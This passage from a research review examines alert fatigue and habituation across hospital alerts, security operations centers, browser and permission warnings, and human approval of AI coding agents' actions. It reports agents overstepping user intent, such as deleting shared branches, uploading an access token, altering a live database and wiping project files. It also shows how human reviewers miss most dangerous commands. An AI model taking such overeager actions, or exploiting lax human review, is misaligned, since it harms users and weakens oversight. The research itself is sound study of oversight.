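The test of desensitization was also weak, because clinicians who saw thousands of reminders a year may have grown used to the format before any of the six new ones appeared. Their response could have been low from the start and stayed there. The researchers acknowledge that the number of alerts may have hidden both effects. They also cite a study from another setting in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. However, the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, which is evidence against a simple version of overload.

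Reducing repeated alerts looks sensible under either explanation, because each repeat takes time and a clinician who has already decided about a patient seldom learns anything from seeing the alert again.

Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2%. After overriding a drug alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who has decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient has good reason to override the alert again, but these figures don't show whether doctors were doing that or had stopped reading the alerts.

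### Bedside monitors and clinicians who give up on alerts

Hospitals have begun to use wearable sensors that track patients' vital signs and alert nurses to signs of deterioration. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found 48 studies that examined the alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 reported positive ones and four were mixed. False or unneeded alerts added to nurses' work and interrupted them, and some staff responded by ignoring alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse. In some cases, staff switched the alarms off because they had found them so tiring.

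Counting studies this way doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it gives small studies as much weight as large ones. A team that leaves its alarms on but ignores them appears to be protected, while abandoning them would at least make the loss of monitoring visible.

Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can miss those who have stopped paying attention to them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, based on interviews with hospital staff, quotes one clinician who found the alerts ineffective: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This clinician may not feel fatigued because they no longer pay attention. A hospital that measured alert fatigue only by questionnaire could record an improvement when its staff started ignoring the alerts.

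In the same interviews, timing also seemed to affect how clinicians responded to alerts. Staff quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One participant described opening a record and finding a request to update the patient's resuscitation status, which wasn't a priority at that moment. Even a correct and important request could fail because it interrupted another task.

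### Alerts at security operations centers

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks. Software flags network activity that matches rules for suspicious behavior, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied one center with nine staff, at a supercomputing facility in Illinois. They analyzed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the center's reports on successful attacks. For the second part of that period, from December 2020 to July 2022, they also worked out why the alerts had occurred:

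| Reason for the alert | Share of 14.4 million alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a known successful attack. Even this may exaggerate how often analysts saw something important, because a single intrusion would account for nearly all of the 1,114 alerts in the first row. In November 2021, an attacker entered a server through an account that had no password and used the server to attack other computers, which set off a burst of 1,101 alerts.

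The burst should have been easy to notice, because the server produced 1,100 alerts in less than four hours, while the average computer on the network produced 0.14 in that time. The first alert came at 3:44 a.m., and an analyst recognized the attack and cut off the server at 7:11. The delay could reflect thin staffing as much as inattention. The center runs around the clock but has fewer staff at night, and among the attacks with recorded times, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m.

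In the second period, a system that blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the alerts without human involvement, but analysts still faced about 13,800 a day. Split equally among nine people who worked every day, that would be roughly 1,500 each, or one every 19 seconds of an eight-hour shift. If none of the blocked alerts belonged to a successful attack, blocking them raised the chance that a remaining alert was real only from about one in 13,000 to one in 7,000. When the positive predictive value is this low, removing half of the false alerts can at best double it.

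The center also couldn't assume it was safe when there were no alerts. Four of the 11 successful attacks during the study were undetectable from the network alerts, so even analysts who examined every alert perfectly would have needed other evidence to find them.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) found that one of several security tools at a research facility produced 15,060 alerts in a week, all from six rules. This count leaves out alerts from the other tools. The facility lets outside researchers connect to parts of its network, so its mix of alerts may differ from a bank's.

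### True alarms that need no action

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and 12 found the number of intrusion alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and other answers differed widely. One survey participant said that one in 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

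Many of the "false" alarms that analysts in the interviews dismissed were what they called benign triggers, alarms that correctly matched a rule but were set off by legitimate activity. For example, a tool might correctly report outdated software that a company has decided to keep. One analyst described a customer who sold a kind of table whose name resembled a command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The center couldn't switch the rule off, because a real attack might match it too.

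This distinction may explain an apparent disagreement in the research. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people at security centers. They worried about the volume of alerts but did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that analysts don't always blame the tool for a benign trigger. But analysts still have to check it, so it takes up their time just as a mistaken alarm does. The same may be true of a drug alert that correctly identifies an interaction the doctor already knows about.

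To remove benign triggers, a detector would need to account for what the organisation sells, which old software it has chosen to keep and when its employees work. More accurate rule matching alone would not be enough. Analysts had more respect for alarms they had written for a particular customer. Commercial tools that gave a one-sentence description and no reason for the alarm earned little respect, because analysts could not tell what to check.

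Some centers also have reason to pass on alarms they doubt. Several people at companies that monitor other organisations' networks said that analysts raised many alarms with customers because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines if they failed to report an attack. These analysts use a lenient criterion, whereas people tend to adopt a strict one when targets are rare. Leniency makes sense for an analyst who faces blame for misses but not for false alarms. However, a larger share of the alarms that customers receive are then false, which gives customers more reason to ignore them.

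The interviews record what analysts believe, so the study gives good reasons why analysts might stop responding to alarms but can't measure how often they do or how many attacks they miss. Most of the participants worked in Britain, and the researchers recruited them through senior managers.

### Alerts that nobody investigates

According to a widely repeated figure, security teams ignore 62% of their alerts because they lack the capacity to handle them. Cybersecurity Insiders' *Restoring SOC Team Confidence Amid Waves of False Positives* (2025) attributes it to a 2024 report by Vectra AI, which sells products in this market. The figure doesn't show how many of the ignored alerts were real, and a team that skips its least suspicious alerts may be using its time well. The workload that Yang and colleagues measured is stronger evidence that people at some centers can't investigate every alert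 closely, though it doesn't show what share they skip.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as occurring when certain measures, including the false positive rate, exceed the level a particular center tolerates. By that definition, a center could have alert fatigue while its analysts still read every alert carefully. A high false positive rate probably causes fatigue, but only the analysts' decisions can show whether they have become less likely to act on a real threat.

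If analysts can't examine every alert, the order in which they work matters. Uetz and colleagues tested rules for ranking alerts on eight datasets containing known attacks. The rules gave higher scores to alerts that were severe, rare or irregular, or that came in clusters or with other kinds of alert from the same computer. They measured each ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and the best combination of rules averaged 0.92.

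Even a score as high as 0.92 leaves a long list of false alerts, because real attacks are so rare. If the scores of real and false alerts follow bell curves of equal width, 0.92 corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2. Analysts who examined only the top 1% of alerts would then see about 37% of the real ones, compared with about 7% if they ranked by severity. If one alert in 10,000 is real overall, only about one in 270 would be real in that top 1%.

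Uetz and colleagues tested only the rankings. They assumed that every alert takes the same time to check and did not measure whether analysts with a better list catch more attacks. That seems likely, since even a tired analyst benefits from seeing more real alerts, but the size of the benefit depends on how carefully analysts read the top of the list.

### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers installed software on the network of Target, an American retailer, to steal customers' credit card data. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought months earlier raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could also have deleted the malicious software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say security teams commonly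 do this because they worry that an automatic response to a false alarm could disrupt the business.

The breach shows that a correct alarm can reach a second team of reviewers and still have no effect, but it can't show that alert fatigue was the reason. Alahmadi and colleagues say only that the team might have been skeptical of the alarm. The team could also have misunderstood it, lacked the staff to investigate it, or disagreed about whose job it was to do so.

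Hindsight also makes the decision look worse than it may have been. People know about this alarm because it turned out to be real, and nobody writes about the false alarms the same team correctly dismissed. If the team received hundreds of similar alarms that week, it may have treated this one like the others. To judge whether fatigue contributed, investigators would need to know how many such alarms the team received, how many it checked, and whether it checked a larger share when there were fewer.

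## Habituation to security warnings and permission prompts

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to new reminders, but those clinicians had already seen thousands of similar ones. Computer security researchers have tested habituation more directly by showing people the same warnings repeatedly and recording their brain activity, their eye movements and whether they followed the warnings.

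### A basic form of learning

Biologists regard habituation as the simplest form of learning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found it in every organism studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. Habituation lets an animal ignore things that have not mattered before and save its energy for things that might.

Vance and colleagues use a theory in which the brain forms a model of a stimulus on first exposure and automatically compares later stimuli with that model. The response weakens when a stimulus matches the model, and attention returns when it doesn't. The response therefore falls with repetition, then partly recovers after a rest because the model fades. It also falls for new stimuli that look like the old one, an effect called generalization.

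Habituation differs from habit, which links a cue to an action that achieves something, such as clicking "accept" to install a program. Habituation requires only repeated exposure, with no action or reward. The two can work together, as when someone barely sees a prompt and clicks "accept" anyway.

Habituation happens without people's awareness, unlike a decision to skip prompts out of trust in the system. A habituated reviewer may intend to check each prompt and still fail to take it in, so asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention is a poor way to detect habituation.

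### Brain scans over a working week

In 2014 Anderson, Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings in a brain scanner and found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply. It dropped less for images of ordinary software. The researchers concluded that laziness and carelessness are not the reasons people tune out warnings.

Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people at the same time each day for five days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times in the same form and another 20 in four different forms, with changes such as a red background or a jiggling window. They rated how severe each warning was. The researchers also showed 20 new software images each day to separate the effect of repetition from that of tiredness.

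Activity in visual areas of the brain fell with each repetition within a session. People also looked at fewer points in each image, from an average of 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. This average fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or roughly 0.75 over a day's four showings, and recovered by 0.37 by the next morning, so a night without warnings restored only about half of the loss.

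If attention keeps recovering only partway, habituation could lower detection over months of review. But the experiment lasted only five days. The eye data suggested that people recovered less as the week went on, while the brain scans showed no reliable trend.

Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not stop it. In the eye-tracking data, habituation was about 35% slower within a session and about 20% slower across the week. The changes did not improve overnight recovery.

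People in the scanner saw 260 images a day and had nothing to gain or lose by reading them. The experiment therefore shows that attention falls, but not that people make worse decisions.

### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues built an app store to test users' decisions, and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data, and quizzed them on these rules beforehand. Students who reviewed too many dangerous apps risked losing course credit.

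The 102 students who took part for long enough saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday. At first they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warning kept changing refused 76%.

These percentages are detection rates in the sense used here. Rarity can't explain their decline, because 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission and risky apps were common throughout.

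The students had other reasons to become careless. Refusing an app meant finding another one, and installing a risky app did no harm because the researchers had made sure the apps were safe. Some students may have sensibly concluded that the warnings were false alarms. But these reasons applied equally to both groups, so they can't easily explain why adherence fell by 32 percentage points in the group with unchanging warnings and only 11 in the other. At the end, the students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

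Some of the changing warnings flashed or spun, so they may have worked because they were conspicuous rather than new. But both groups started at 87%, which suggests that conspicuousness alone made little difference. It is less clear how long the benefit would last. The researchers had 16 versions and gave each student four different ones every four days. An organisation that needs its reviewers to stay alert for years would eventually run out of new designs.

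### Routine notices and rare warnings

Because habituation generalizes, people can tune out a warning the first time they see it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings* with 600 people who sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, a notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue". Each person also saw one security message, either after the first picture or after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notices.

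One message, a request for the user's location, looked very much like the routine notice. The regression results imply that about 25% of people accepted it after one picture and 46% after fifteen. Acceptance of a somewhat similar-looking request to install a browser extension rose from 25% to 39%, but that increase only just reached significance on a one-sided test.

After the routine notices, people were no more likely to accept two less similar messages, one offering to save a program and the other to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which can carry malicious code. The researchers conclude that resemblance drives the effect. But hardly anyone accepted these two messages to begin with, so the experiment may have missed a small effect. People also answered the message about saving a program faster after the routine notices (*p* = .021), although the researchers count it as unaffected.

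To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People took about as long to respond to the duck after fifteen pictures as after one, while their response time to the location request fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1, and general tiredness should have affected both. The researchers acknowledge that people might have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click, explanations that are harder to rule out.

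The same team's 2025 paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, adds two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that making warnings look different from routine notifications, or requiring a different kind of response, reduces the carry-over. It also argues that this carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell warnings and notifications apart. If so, teaching reviewers to recognize an important prompt may not be enough when it looks like the hundreds of routine prompts they have already approved.

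### Consent dialogs

Böhme and Köpsell found signs outside the laboratory that habituation generalizes from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept* (2010), they showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Fewer people consented when the wording was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. People were more likely to consent when the dialog looked more like a software license agreement.

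Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory license agreements had taught people to accept such dialogs blindly. That is plausible, but habit could explain the result as well as habituation does. People are used to clicking "accept" to install software, so a familiar dialog might trigger the click even in someone who has noticed it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many license agreements each person had seen and whether they had read this dialog.

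Later studies of cookie notices found that a notice's design can largely determine whether people accept. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. When the options were off by default, fewer than one in 1,000 visitors agreed to every use of cookies. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested consent dialogs on 150 students and found that a default button made them more likely to accept and less likely to remember what they had chosen. A record of what the students accepted would not show that some of them hardly knew what they had agreed to.

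### Android permissions

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel. About 90% of apps triggered such a list. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched other users install an app on their own phones.

About 17% of participants in each study looked at the permissions. Among the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, four looked, ten knew about the permissions but did not look, and ten did not know that the page listed them. Three of those who knew said they used to look but had stopped. One woman had gradually stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

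These accounts are consistent with habituation, but also with people reasonably concluding that the lists were not much use. People who had never noticed the lists could not have gradually lost interest in them, though they might have overlooked them because the lists resembled other installation screens. Two people thought the page contained legal terms and had never read it.

Even users who looked at permissions often misunderstood them. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Those who said they had looked at permissions during their last installation got 30% of the questions right, compared with 19% for the others. If these figures are typical, people read and fully understand only about one permission in 20 (0.175 × 0.30). The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones,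 but most permissions would go unread however the answers were scored.

Android later let users grant permissions individually, so these figures describe an older design. The study still shows how a permission system can fail before users have had time to tire of it.

### Browser warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) provides the strongest evidence that people do not inevitably ignore warnings. It recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary use.

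Browsers show malware and phishing warnings when a site is on a list of sites that spread harmful software or trick visitors into revealing passwords. Nearly all of these warnings are correct. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, but often the site's server is misconfigured.

| Warning | Share of warnings that people clicked through | Clicks needed to continue |
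|---|---|---|
| Firefox, malware | 7% | 1 |
| Firefox, phishing | 9% | 1 |
| Chrome, phishing | 18% | 2 |
| Chrome, malware | 23% | 2 |
| Firefox, SSL | 33% | 3 |
| Chrome, SSL | 70% | 1 |

People heeded every kind of warning more often than not, except Chrome's SSL warning. Earlier laboratory studies of SSL warnings similar to Firefox's had found that 55% to 80% of people clicked through. In one study, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments in which participants must get past a warning to finish a task may therefore exaggerate how often people ignore warnings at home.

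The browser data came only from people who had agreed to share it, and they may differ from other users. Akhawe and Felt also could not tell whether people who left a page had understood the warning or had just been frightened. This distinction hardly matters for malware warnings, since leaving is almost always the right response.

Part of the gap between the two SSL warnings comes from how often each browser showed them. Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one suspicious site and visits a second one nine times. Firefox would show two warnings, and the person would click through one, or 50%. Chrome would show ten, and the same person would click through nine, or 90%. Chrome also blocked people from bypassing SSL warnings on some important sites, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

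### What separates heeded warnings from ignored ones

How often people see a dialog clearly matters in experiments that vary it. Vance and colleagues (2018) describe a study in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. The field data are harder to interpret. The most common SSL error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of them. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those. People also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warning faster, about half the time within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

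Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue from frequent warnings. But an untrusted issuer error appears on every visit to the affected site, so regular visitors may already know that the site is safe. An expired certificate is more likely to surprise them. People may therefore also have the best reason to dismiss the common warning.

People heeded malware warnings and ignored Chrome's SSL warnings, and frequency alone can't explain the difference. Over about five weeks, Chrome users who saw any SSL warnings saw an average of 3.7, while those who saw any malware warnings saw 2.8. The warnings differed much more in how often they were right, or their positive predictive value. Positive predictive value probably matters a great deal, but the browser data can't prove it because the warnings also differed in wording and in the harm they described.

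Both numbers are also much smaller than the 4.7 warnings per weekday in the phone experiment. People who see a warning a few times a month have little chance to habituate to it, so the browser results do not contradict the laboratory evidence.

Extra clicks deter people less than designers had expected. People dismissed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one. Of the people who made the first two clicks needed to bypass Firefox's SSL warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then click as often as necessary.

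Yet one extra click can have a large effect on how people respond to cookie notices. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, used a browser extension to vary the notices people saw. Hiding the alternatives to acceptance behind another click was the most effective of the manipulative designs they tested. The effects may differ because people who click through a security warning already want to reach a particular page, while many people care too little about cookies to look for a hidden option. So a second "are you sure?" may not stop a reviewer who has decided to approve an action, but a reviewer without a strong opinion may approve it if rejecting it takes more work.

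Better wording and layout can lead more people to heed a warning, even if it appears just as often and is no more accurate. When Google redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people visually towards the safe choice, the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Reeder, Felt and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed more than 6,000 people as they encountered real warnings, notes that better designs have made people more likely to heed warnings but that many still do not understand them.

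People may also reject a warning's advice because it annoys them, even when they notice it. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) describes research on mobile security notifications in which people who felt more fear than irritation tended to follow the advice, while those who felt more irritation tended to reject it. A more striking design might therefore regain a habituated user's attention but further annoy an irritated one.

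A malware warning can work even if nobody understands it, because leaving the page is nearly always the right response. But a reviewer of an agent's actions has to read each request to find the errors, since rejecting every request would stop the work and approving every request would let all the errors through.

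## How people approve the work of AI agents

Like people who see many security warnings, users of AI agents face a stream of requests that look alike, but nearly all of these requests are for something the user wants. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In early 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned that so much clicking leads to approval fatigue.

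Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehavior includes examples of the errors a reviewer needs to catch. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project's code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes these errors to overeagerness, meaning the agent went further than the user intended. Such errors are hard to spot because each is a plausible step in the task. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", a command that deletes branches looks right, even if it would also delete colleagues' work.

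### Why requests multiply

An agent works in a loop. Its language model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note that one session can take hundreds of these steps, and that users who want to approve everything may have to answer hundreds of prompts.

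The software could run safe actions without approval, but it often can't identify them. Rules about reading and editing files cover only the agent's built-in tools, but agents also run shell commands, which can do almost anything. Developers add filters that check the text of a command, but the same text can have different effects. A command that builds a program, for example, may run scripts that change files elsewhere. A filter strict enough to stop harmful commands will therefore also prompt the user about many harmless ones.

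Some agents run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can access. If a legitimate command fails there, the software may ask the user for permission to run it again outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that these repeated requests lead users to turn off the sandbox.

Better agents may also generate more approval requests, because people give them longer tasks. If an agent makes half as many errors per action but takes four times as many actions, its user has four times as many requests to read and twice as many errors to find.

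### How developers say they answer

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

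About 77% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. A developer who skims requests to read ordinary files but studies every deletion could approve nearly everything and still catch most of the serious errors.

These answers probably make reviewers look more careful than they are, partly because people don't notice their own habituation. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, since 70% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so they may care more about permissions than most developers do.

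### Damage to files

Reading only the risky requests works if users can tell from the prompt which ones are risky. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm to someone, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. The researchers judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports.

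In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Even a developer who carefully checks every deletion request would miss a deletion inside such a script.

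Turning prompts off for one task can leave later work unprotected. One user disabled an agent's protection against deleting files to let it clear out duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described permanent loss of at least some data.

In these reports, review was more often absent than uninformative. But the researchers had no separate category for users who approved a clear prompt without reading it, which people may be reluctant to admit in public. The reports also leave out the harmful actions that users refused, so although they show ways review can fail, we can't use them to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

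### A trial with dangerous commands

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests, up from 93% a few months earlier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The increase could reflect better agents, less careful users or a different mix of users and prompts. Anthropic does not say how many prompts either figure is based on.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval before starting work. Anthropic treats the difference between this rate and the rate for commands as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but users may also change their minds about what to build when they read a plan, so they may reject many plans that contain no error.

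Anthropic measured detection directly in a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

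The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
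| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, together they would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group.

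Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already been in the habit of clicking through prompts at work, or they may never have read such prompts, like many of the Android users who ignored permission lists.

The low detection rate may partly reflect the setting. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and participants in laboratory studies of browser warnings have said they clicked through because they felt safe. Developers working on a live system might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were easier to recognize as dangerous than the overeager actions in Anthropic's log.

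Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and says that customers on its business plans who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The counts are detailed enough to take seriously, but Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers or the check refused safe commands during the trial, so the comparison covers *h* but not *f*.

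The check did somewhat worse on real errors. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. Anthropic also wrote that the check was not a drop-in replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The trial doesn't contradict that, because few of the testers seem to have reviewed carefully.

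### People who caught more

People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, so they caught about 60%.

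Several differences could explain why they caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. Errors made up 39% of the actions, their session was short, and the prompts described actions in everyday terms. Given the low-prevalence effect and habituation, we would expect better detection under these conditions. But the two studies also used different people, tasks and kinds of error, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

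Reducing the number of prompts did not help in this experiment. A second group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than in the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and participants approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

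If the number of prompts were the main cause of careless approval, this group should have done better. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and people who had written rules may have felt protected by them. The experiment can't identify the reason because Yan compared whole permission systems that differed in several ways.

### Automated approval becomes the default

Many Claude Code users had already given up some review before Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, many of them broad enough to allow almost any command. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

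Anthropic announced on August 7 that the automated check would replace individual approvals by default in new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting a week later. Companies on its Enterprise plan still had to opt in. In October it said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, and Anthropic recommends doing so for high-stakes changes to live systems. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic staff as saying that "almost every single person" at the company already used the automated mode.

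In this case, human review was catching few errors before Anthropic stopped requiring it by default. Anthropic published no earlier trial, so it is unclear whether detection fell as the agent improved or was low from the start.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, all from account holders who had agreed to share their data. A language model graded the harm in each session. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

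This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be 0.063% for manual sessions and 0.072% for automated ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind it flagged.

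### Reviewing agents' code over months

A person answering a permission prompt usually approves one action, while a code reviewer judges a finished piece of work. Before a pull request becomes part of a project, a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied whether people become more lenient as they review more pull requests written by agents.

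They used records from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with at least 100 stars (a sign of popularity). The records cover about seven months of 2025. Yu and colleagues chose the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled each tenth across reviewers:

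| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments, which is why the approval rates are far lower than for permission prompts. Approval rose unevenly across the tenths. When Yu and colleagues instead split each person's reviews into two halves, approval rose from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change. The typical delay between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

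Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written code from the same projects to check whether reviewers had become more lenient in general. Of these reviewers, 728 had also reviewed agents' code. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written pull requests and 30.7% of agents' pull requests. By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' code.

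The comparison makes a general rise in leniency unlikely, but it tracks groups of reviewers from month to month, not the same individuals. Developers may also have increasingly given agents the easy work and kept the hard work for themselves, which would explain why approval rose for agents' code and fell for human-written code even if reviewers were as strict as ever. The size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because changes of the same size can differ in difficulty.

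Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have reasonably come to trust agents whose code had proved good. They may have approved code to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have grown used to agents' code and stopped inspecting it closely, the explanation the researchers favor.

Their main evidence for habituation is that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments do not measure how thoroughly a reviewer inspects code, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

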